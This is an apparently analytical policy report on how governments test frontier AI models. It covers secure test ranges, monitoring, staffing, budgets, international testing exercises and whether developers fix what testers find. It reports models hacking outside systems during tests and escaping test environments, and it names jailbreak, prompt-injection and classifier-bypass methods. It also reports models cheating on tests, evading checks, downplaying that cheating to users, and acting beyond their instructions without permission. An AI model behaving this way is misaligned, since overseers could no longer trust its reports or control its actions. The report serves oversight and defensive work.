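Developers and their contractors made similar mistakes in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment open to the internet. UK AISI's post on Astra also links to a Reuters story of 5 August about a Meta model that reportedly hacked another company during testing.

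On 4 August, the day UK AISI published its account, a second outside tester reported more incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models in the two testers' cases sometimes succeeded in compromising other organisations' systems.

The causes differed. UK AISI left the connection open on purpose, in Anthropic's case it was open by mistake, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their test environment. Strict control of outgoing traffic should deal with the first two causes, but a site that relies on a single barrier is still exposed to a model that can break through it. Anthropic's case shows why a tester should itself check a contractor's environment before connecting a model to it.

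### What a state test site needs

Isolation matters most, because it works even if nobody predicts what the model will do. A cyber range should have no route to the internet by default. If agents need software tools, staff can copy them into the range beforehand or provide a gateway that allows only approved downloads. Isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker can search the web and contact people. Testers can simulate those parts, as UK AISI did in September, and reserve live internet access for the rare question they can't answer any other way.

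Before each series of tests, staff should try to get out of the range themselves. A person or program checking the connections from inside would have a good chance of finding an open route like the one in Anthropic's case. The site should repeat this check and reconsider its old decisions whenever it receives a stronger model.

Tests need live monitoring because isolation can fail. The monitor should compare each connection and command with a list of what the test allows, rather than only look for known signs of an attack. It should run outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change it. A small team can't watch 122 long runs closely, so software has to do most of the monitoring and alert a person when it finds something unusual.

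The team should agree on stopping rules before testing starts. Any contact with a system outside the range should automatically pause that run and save its records. If there are signs that the agent has reached real people or is working with other agents, the person on duty should stop the whole series without needing a manager's approval. Any automated reply to a request for permission should be a refusal. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models in July, but a rule tied to the first outside contact could have ended the activity on 25 July.

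**Protecting the weights.** When a developer hosts the model, the test site holds only passwords or keys, which should never be on the machine where the agent runs its commands. If the government hosts a closed model, for instance for classified tests, it should keep the weights on separate computers and strictly limit outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so copying it out at one gigabyte a day would take nearly three years.

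A test site also has to be able to tell people when something has gone wrong. Before publishing its account, UK AISI notified GitHub and contacted other affected parties. GitHub helped to remove what the agent had left behind and to inform the users the agent had contacted. UK AISI could do this because it had complete records of the runs, which staff searched with software and then read. A site should keep such records for every test and have contacts at the large internet platforms before it needs them. UK AISI was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so there may be earlier cases in which the people affected were never told.

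## What staff, training, money and computing does a programme need?

A programme needs staff to build the isolated test sites, watch the runs and read the records afterwards. Few people can do this work, and governments compete for them with developers and security firms. A House of Commons committee concluded in 2026 that UK AISI's work depends partly on "its ability to access talent", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

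### Who does the work

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised eight openings. Its teams covered core technology, cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence (how AI can sway people), alignment (whether models behave as intended) and red teaming. A complete programme needs roughly these roles.

| Role | Work | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Design tests, get the model's best performance and study its behaviour | A poor setup makes the model look weaker than it is |
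| Software engineers | Build simulated networks and the software that runs and records each attempt | A misconfigured router or an impossible task spoils the result |
| Cyber specialists | Plan realistic attacks and judge what a model's success would mean outside the test | Officials mistake skill at puzzles for skill at real attacks |
| Biologists and chemists | Write questions, supervise laboratory trials and check answers | Nobody notices that a convincing recipe is wrong, or that a dull one works |
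| Statisticians | Decide how many attempts to run and what the results support | Officials treat a chance difference as a real one |
| Security staff | Guard passwords and weights, monitor the runs and stop them | An agent acts on the internet for days before anyone notices |
| Liaison and policy staff | Negotiate access, report flaws to developers and brief ministers | Models arrive late, or findings never reach anyone who can act on them |

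In practice the roles overlap. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert lists writing reports and working with policy colleagues among the duties, and its *Research Scientist* advert lists mentoring junior researchers. None of the eight openings in October was for a statistician, so the researchers probably do much of the statistics themselves. That may be enough for routine tests, but a trial with novices in a laboratory needs a statistician from the start, because nobody can repair a badly designed trial afterwards.

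### Pay

UK AISI pays its researchers outside the British civil service's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary. The table compares the pay scale in UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recent advert for technical staff, with industry pay. The industry figures come from research by the SANS Institute, a security training company, which ITPro reported in July 2026 in *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*. The conversions into pounds use ITPro's exchange rate.

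| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| UK AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| UK AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| UK AISI, level 7 | £145,000 |
| Industry, AI security engineer (average) | $185,000 (about £138,000) |
| Industry, AI red team specialist | Up to $220,000 (about £164,000) |
| Industry, AI governance, risk and compliance lead | $240,000 (about £179,000) |

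At level 7 the base salary is £74,605, so the allowance nearly doubles the pay. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. With the pension included, the top of the scale compares well with ordinary security jobs.

The scale may be falling behind, however. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of what appears to be an older advert, gives the same £145,000 at level 7 but a base salary of only £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so researchers at that level get a somewhat larger pension contribution but no rise in total salary.

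Developers pay far more than the security industry does. The Indian Express reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty". A government can't realistically match those offers. If UK AISI paid 100 technical staff £435,000 each, three times its current top rate, their salaries would take up about two-thirds of its annual budget and still be well below what developers offer.

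A government testing programme can offer recruits early access to several companies' models, freedom from commercial pressure and direct influence on policy. These matter most to people who already worry about AI risks. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, describes staff who came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. Such recruits bring recent knowledge of how developers work, but hiring them can create conflicts of interest.

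### Hiring and security clearance

Candidates for technical posts at UK AISI submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. This matters because much of the field's experience is in California. An American leads one of AISI's red teams.

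Security clearance narrows the choice of staff. All staff need a criminal record check and basic personnel vetting before they start. The two intermediate levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An engineer who moves to the UK from San Francisco can therefore start on unclassified tests but may wait years before working with the most sensitive intelligence.

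A sensible programme would divide its work by security clearance. Most staff can test models with unclassified material, while a smaller cleared group handles classified questions and checks whether the unclassified tests miss anything important. The cleared group could easily become a bottleneck, since its members need both technical skill and a long record of residence.

Secondments, in which people work for the programme while their usual employer keeps their job open, are quicker than permanent hiring. UK AISI takes some staff this way. Secondees from an intelligence agency or a university bring knowledge that would take years to teach. A secondee from a developer would know its models best but could hardly judge them neutrally.

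Private training programmes are another source of recruits. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says that alumni of its programmes went on to the British institute, Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

In December 2025, the United States launched the US Tech Force, a general programme for bringing technical specialists into government. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for terms of about two years. It advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, and private companies can lend it experienced managers. Executive Order 14409 gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the routes into the Tech Force for cybersecurity specialists. The order doesn't assign any of these recruits to the testing centre, and it places the instruction among measures to defend government systems. The expansion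 may therefore help the agencies that repair networks more than it helps the testing centre.

### Training existing officials

Governments already employ people who understand networks, pathogens and chemical weapons. Teaching a security specialist how to test a language model is often easier than teaching a language-model researcher how attackers work. The specialist needs to learn how to connect a model to tools, recognise a refusal, read the record of a long run and spot signs of cheating. A few months alongside an experienced team would probably be enough to learn routine testing, but learning to design new tests takes longer.

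Britain plans to expand training of this kind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a centre in Manchester, under the National Cyber Security Centre, to train government cyber and AI experts. UK AISI gives its staff five learning days a year and money for courses and conferences.

The officials who receive the results need some training too. Wallich, interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, argued that governments must expand their capacity faster, including their ability to interpret how AI systems behave. A minister's adviser should know why one successful simulated attack is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than ten failed ones are that it is safe, but doesn't need to run the attacks.

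### How long people stay

Neither the British nor the American institute seems to publish a turnover rate, but in a job advert reproduced in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI asks applicants to be able to stay for at least 24 months. If 100 technical staff stayed for two years on average, the institute would have to replace 50 every year, or about one a week. Experienced staff would spend much of their time interviewing and training replacements.

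AISI's senior staff have changed. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was inviting interest in the research director post. ABC News reported that the American centre had also lost staff.

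Some turnover is useful because it brings in people who have just left a developer and know how its current models work. But a programme loses knowledge each time someone leaves, such as why a test has a particular time limit or which shortcut an earlier model found. It needs good written records and a few people who stay beyond a single fixed term.

### Budgets and headcounts

The bodies report their money in different ways, so the table is a rough guide to scale.

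| Body | Funding | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | AISI's own figures, which Mint repeated in September 2026 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | About $10 million a year | No figure found | Associated Press, November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Shares the budget of a larger Commission department | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | European Commission, 2025 |
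| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | No figure found | Canadian government, 2024 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to establish it | No figure found | Australia's National AI Plan, December 2025 |

The EU office's larger headcount includes many people who write guidance, enforce the AI Act or promote the use of AI, whereas the figure for Britain's AISI counts only technical staff and excludes those in policy, operations and strategy. AISI had just over 30 technical staff according to an older version of its website, so its technical team has since more than tripled.

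The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British centre's, while the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put it at roughly one-tenth. Both are reasonable roundings, since the British budget of £66 million is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, or nearly nine times the American figure.

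The Federation called the centre's funding "precarious" and cited reports that NIST's offices were crumbling. It also said the centre's evaluations were rigorous, so a small team can do good work. The $10 million is very little for a centre with such a wide remit, though it understates what the United States spends on testing, because the NSA and other agencies that help with classified tests have their own budgets.

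### The British figures

Four figures for UK AISI's funding are in circulation, and they measure different things.

The government's 2025 Spending Review allocated **£240 million** to the institute. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. Civil Service World doesn't say what period the money covers, but the review set most day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says the research funding agency's money from the same settlement covers four years, 2026 to 2030. The institute's £240 million would be £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four.

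AISI publishes an annual figure of £66 million. This falls between those two averages, so the two official figures are reasonably consistent. They almost certainly cover much of the same money, so adding them would count that money twice.

**£360 million** comes from the New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, which gives no period or source for the figure. It equals the £240 million from the Spending Review plus the £120 million announced that October, but the report appeared five months before that announcement. The figure may combine the Spending Review money with earlier funding, but adding the initial £100 million that the government gave in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute brings the total to only £340 million. £360 million is best left out of comparisons until an official document explains it.

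HM Treasury announced £120 million of new money in October 2026 for testing, research and the development of technical standards, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that it was in the Budget. The Treasury didn't say what period the money covers, although it did for a smaller AI research body in the same announcement. If the institute spends the money over three years, its annual budget will rise by £40 million, to about £106 million.

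The £66 million is the figure to compare with the American $10 million, because both are annual. The October money will widen the funding gap, but the number of British testers may not grow as much as the funding, because two other bodies will want to hire many of the same people. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, and the Treasury announced £70 million for a new centre that will look for cyber weaknesses.

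### Computing

A government needs less computing power to test a model than a developer needs to train one. With a closed model, the developer usually supplies the chips that run it, and the government supplies ordinary servers for the simulated networks. If anyone can download the model, the government has to run it itself.

A leading AI chip has about 190 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a trillion-weight model (about 1,000 gigabytes) needs at least six chips, plus memory for the text being processed. Fully retraining that model to look for hidden abilities can take about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or more than 80 such chips. Testers often adjust only a small part of the model instead, which takes less memory but may reveal less.

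UK AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. That is the value of a programme shared with other researchers, so it shouldn't be counted in the institute's budget. Under this arrangement, the institute doesn't have to buy machines that would be out of date in a few years. But a facility with many outside users is poorly suited to holding a developer's secret weights or classified questions, so a programme also needs some secure machines of its own.

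### A capacity example

Suppose that testing one model takes four teams of three people a month, or 12 person-months. The teams might cover cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and unprompted behaviour. These numbers are illustrative, not any institute's actual staffing.

Testing ten models a year would take 120 person-months, the work of ten full-time staff. Ten staff on an average salary of £100,000 would cost a little under £1.2 million a year, including pension contributions at UK AISI's rate. UK AISI offers at least 25 days of leave, 8 public holidays, 5 days for learning and 3 for volunteering, a total of at least 41 out of about 260 working days. To cover those days, the programme would need 12 people.

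This works only if the models arrive one at a time. If three arrive together, the programme needs 36 people to test them at the same time. A team of 12 could test them one after another, but the third result would come after three months, too late for the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409.

The releases of September 2026 show how unevenly testing work can arrive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. If each had needed 30 days of testing beforehand, at least three tests would have overlapped from 23 August to 2 September, requiring 36 people. All four would have overlapped on 31 August, requiring 48.

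UK AISI did not test on that timetable. According to The Tribune, it was still testing Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October, before wider release. Political decisions can also bunch the work. When the American government lifts a block on British access, as it did that autumn, UK AISI may receive several models at once.

In a programme with 36 testers, the ten models would take up only about 28 per cent of the testers' time, so it makes sense to employ researchers who spend most of the year building new tests and studying safeguards, then switch to urgent testing when models arrive. UK AISI can do this because 36 people are about a third of its technical staff. At British rates, the whole American budget would pay for about 65 people, with nothing left for offices, equipment or computing.

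Even a large team can't move people freely between subjects, because a network engineer can't do a virologist's work. Testing three models at once would require nine people who can assess biological and chemical risks. A programme should plan its staffing for the busiest month in the subjects where specialists are scarcest, and use its more flexible staff for the other subjects.

### Automated tests and shared software

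Software can save the most time in the busiest months, because a computer can run hundreds of attempts overnight. UK AISI has released its main testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them and a "scorer" that marks the results. Testers can run the same test on another model, and Inspect records each attempt for staff to read.

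Shared software saves each institute from writing and checking its own code for connecting models to tools and recording what the models do, so a country with a dozen testers can start from work that others have already done. But institutes that share software may also share its mistakes. If a scorer marks correct answers wrong, several institutes could publish the same false result and appear to confirm one another. Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data, so a government should share the software but keep its most important test questions private.

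Automated tests go out of date as models improve. By May 2026, UK AISI was developing new methods for its cyber tests, ITPro reported. Automation therefore means less work running tests and more work writing them and checking the results, and this work needs more experienced staff.

Testers increasingly use AI models to mark answers and read long records. A government that relies on one company's model to assess that company's products, or a rival's, can't be sure the results are unbiased. Using models from at least two developers and having people check a random sample would reduce the risk of bias. If a model's marks match those of human markers in 95 of 100 sampled cases, staff still need to look at the other five, because the errors may all be in the most dangerous category.

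### Contractors and public contests

Governments can use contractors to bring in specialists for a few months when they could not employ them full time. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for its AI Office, divided into lots that included cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control over AI. This lets the office expand testing faster than it could by hiring permanent staff.

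But contractors often also need work from developers. Irregular, for example, assesses OpenAI's models and sells the kind of expertise a government would want to buy. A firm that earns most of its income from developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even when a government pays for the test. Governments can require firms to disclose their clients and bar them from testing the models of a company that has recently paid them, although in a small field this may exclude the best candidates.

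Contractors also take much of what they learn with them when they leave. A government should own the test code and records, and its own staff should be able to repeat the most important results.

Public contests can bring in many more people. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with UK AISI's support, in which outsiders competed for prizes. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. No government team could have tried so many approaches by hand. Contests are a good way to find weaknesses in chatbots and agents, but they are unsuitable for secret models or for questions about weapons, and the organisers have to check thousands of results.

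### The international network

Institutes in different countries can also divide the work. The group that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (DSIT, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, May 2026). Its members have run at least three joint testing exercises.

In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made up facts when answering questions about a text. The members found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results.

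The second exercise tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and used both people and an AI model to mark the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied between languages. One country would struggle to do this work alone, because it needs native speakers to notice answers that are harmful in context.

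The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber skills. Singapore led the work on the first two subjects and Britain led the third. Participants used existing public tests and looked mainly for problems with the testing methods, such as a faulty tool or a tight limit on steps that makes an agent fail.

The exercises addressed a complaint from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by Raconteur, that the British and American institutes use different methods. If several governments agreed on one test, a developer would have to prepare only once, and the testers would have more time for questions that others had not covered. But every country using the test would have the same blind spots, and members might settle for a test that none of their governments found inconvenient.

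The network is unlikely to help much in a month like September 2026. Its published exercises used models that were already available, and they took weeks or months to organise. Members would need each developer's permission to share an unreleased model, and many don't have staff with the right clearance. Agreements between two countries can allow closer cooperation. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and information about frontier models, and their agreement allows for staff exchanges. Australia could then rely on some British results instead of repeating every test, but it would need enough testers of its own to check a few of those results.

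## Do developers change their models because of government tests?

Spending on testers is worthwhile only if somebody acts on what they find. The clearest evidence that a test changed a model would be a case where government testers find a weakness, the developer fixes it, the testers have less success when they try again, and there is some reason to think the developer would not have found the weakness alone. Few public cases meet all four conditions, and most of them rely mainly on the developer's account.

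### The first joint tests

When the American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, NIST said it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their testers routinely got past Claude's built-in safeguards, often with methods that were already public. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of public cyber challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 per cent.

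The institutes published their report on Claude about four weeks after the model went on sale, and their report on o1 about two weeks after. Neither report recorded a fix. The exercise showed that two governments could test an unreleased model together, but it is very weak evidence that testing changes models.

### The companies' accounts of 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies described a year of repeated work with CAISI and UK AISI. The fastest fix came after CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two software flaws with hidden instructions to the agent. OpenAI made the repair in one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product but did this red-teaming after its release, so OpenAI's own checks had already missed the flaws. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest.

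The work on biological misuse lasted longer, from May to August 2025. UK AISI attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two met roughly every week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and in response OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its rules against users and retrained some of its filters. One group of flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs through unchecked.

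UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing safeguards that work across a range of forbidden requests. By the end it could still find them, but only with sophisticated techniques. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, and their attempts triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one. This is the best case on record because it includes a retest with a better result. It is harder to tell what OpenAI would have found alone, because other testers also spent more than 5,000 hours on the same safeguards.

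Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers attacks on the company's filters, called classifiers. Government testers found that material could get past the classifiers if it carried a false note saying a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded the whole harmful exchange so that the classifiers did not recognise it, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to handle that kind of attack in general. A redesign is stronger evidence of influence than a patch, because it takes more work and protects against attacks nobody has tried yet. Anthropic gave no repair times and did not separate the American findings from the British ones.

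Both governments endorsed these accounts without adding to them. NIST (2025) wrote of "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts, as did the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. So each account has only one source, the company itself. The companies had an interest in making the partnership look productive, but they also admitted to embarrassing flaws, which makes the individual cases believable. The posts don't show how many findings the companies left unaddressed.

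### What the 2026 system cards add

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests that informed its release. The 2026 cards contain less flattering results.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on the next model, in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and jailbreaking did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked on the specific jailbreaks before launch, then released the model even though UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

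This is good evidence that government testing added something to the work of OpenAI and private testers. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, and four private teams had attacked the safeguards for over a month, but UK AISI still got through. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model, which a criminal could not, but the private teams had that advantage too.

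It is weaker evidence that the fixes made the model much safer. A model can still be vulnerable to new attacks after its developer blocks every one it hears about, so the number of blocked jailbreaks is a poor measure of progress. The card doesn't report whether jailbreaks took longer to find in later rounds.

UK AISI's findings about model behaviour seem to have led to fewer changes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in the institute's cyber tests. In another test it sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it expected, then played down the cheating in its message to the user. OpenAI published these results but described no change to the model in response. This may be partly because nobody has a reliable way to train out a tendency to cheat, whereas a company can retrain a filter quickly.

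### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026 a weakness found by a private company, rather than a government, led to a much more drastic response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got round its safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

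According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers were among the teams that attacked Fable 5 before its release, and none of the teams found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's bypass was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the bypass more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

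CAISI's part in this was the retest, which helped the government decide that the model could return. The table compares the main safeguard cases.

| Case | Who found the weakness | Fix | Government retest | Would the developer have missed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Within one business day | None reported | It already had, in a released product |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | UK AISI | Product, enforcement and filters | Yes, with better results | Unclear, as others were testing too |
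| Anthropic's classifiers, to 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Patches and one redesign | Yes, on newer versions, but no scores | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI | Work on each reported jailbreak | Yes, and each round found more | Probably |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | New classifier | Yes, by CAISI | It had, but so had the government testers |

Nearly all the documented fixes changed the filters, monitoring and product around the model and left the model's own capabilities unchanged. These fixes protect the public from misuse of a model that stays on the company's servers, but they do nothing if someone steals the weights, and they would be easy to remove from a model that anyone can download.

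### Decisions about release

No developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of a government test result. The government altered two releases in June 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* called the Fable 5 order the first of its kind. But the letter to Anthropic didn't detail the security concern, and the order's known trigger was Amazon's report.

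On 26 June OpenAI limited the other release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government requested this after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. General release followed on 9 July. Neither side has published a worrying test result, though officials may well have had one. Sam Altman did not object to extensive testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The two-week delay was useful because the private teams were still testing the safeguards by attacking them.

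Companies have attributed their most costly decisions to their own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners after its own staff used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. UK AISI published its results only after Anthropic announced the restriction. AISI may have told Anthropic something privately before then, but Anthropic's explanation didn't depend on it.

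OpenAI gave a similar account in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that the model did more than users had asked, sometimes without permission, and misrepresented what it had done. UK AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra overstep its instructions in simulations, so government testers were looking for this kind of problem. Neither press report mentions a government test as a reason for the delay.

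On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed another frontier model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. The company also limited its employees' use of the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. Amodei suggested that a new law could give the American testing centre the power, which it did not have, to decide when a pause is warranted.

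These explanations come from companies that would rather appear to have chosen a delay than to have accepted one, and confidential test results could have influenced any of their decisions. Still, the pattern makes sense, because retraining a filter takes some engineering time and annoys some users, while delaying a new model by six weeks loses sales and perhaps a lead over competitors. Under a voluntary agreement, testers can expect developers to make small changes more often than they delay a release.

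Developers don't treat a government test as a condition of release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to UK AISI.

### Other uses of the results

A test can be useful even if the developer changes nothing. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it had a way in. A company can respond by watching its network more closely, whatever OpenAI does. Companies could use UK AISI's posts on Mythos and Zero Energy in the same way, and the National Cyber Security Centre added its own warning to the Zero Energy post.

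UK AISI also lists improving the government's understanding of AI risks as one of the two aims of its safeguard work. Its influence on ministers is hard to trace because advice is mostly private and ministers who take it rarely name the test behind it.

CAISI has used public reports to warn customers against using foreign models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including some private ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights itself and tested general ability, cost, security and whether the models' answers repeated Chinese government narratives.

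The largest differences were in security. In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent. The best American model also solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks.

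There is no public sign that DeepSeek changed a model in response to CAISI's report. The hijacking result is useful to anyone considering building an agent on DeepSeek, but the report as a whole is less neutral than a safety test should be. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that American AI dominates, and CAISI's remit includes promoting American technology. A score for political narratives may matter to a buyer, but it belongs in a separate report from the hijacking score. The cost comparison depended on prices that change every few months, and outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks.

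### What outsiders cannot check

Most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations remain unpublished. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing them, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unpublished evaluations may include some that prevented a dangerous release and some that had no effect.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the finished report never came out, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they could have fixed the flaws, but without the report outsiders can't compare the findings with any changes the companies made.

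Testers have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they could still publish which version they tested, how serious the weakness was, when the developer fixed it and whether a second attempt succeeded. A system card can include the same facts, but the developer decides which of the government's findings appear in it.

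## What obliges a developer to submit a model, and can the state stop a release?

Developers in Britain and the United States take part in government testing by choice, so they can decide which findings to publish. UK AISI and its American counterpart cannot demand a model or stop its release. The law is stricter in the European Union and China, and the American government has once used export law to force a company to withdraw models. The table covers the main testing arrangements as of early December 2026, starting with the least binding.

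| Arrangement | Must the developer submit the model? | When? | Who tests? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British practice | No | By agreement, often before release | UK AISI | Advice to the developer and to ministers |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models count | The order sets no penalty and no ban |
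| EU AI Act | If the European Commission asks for access | Mainly once the model is on the European market | The developer, and if necessary the AI Office or experts it appoints | An order to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Yes, for most public chatbots | Before the service opens | The developer or a firm it hires, with checks by officials | The service cannot lawfully open |

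### Britain

UK AISI has to ask the developer for each model, and a developer that refuses, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, does not break the law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by August 2026 its AI minister had only declined to rule out legislation.

A British law would also have less force than an American one, because nearly all the developers are outside Britain. Parliament could bar companies from selling untested models in Britain, but a developer might then release its model everywhere else, and attackers abroad could still use it against British networks.

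### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

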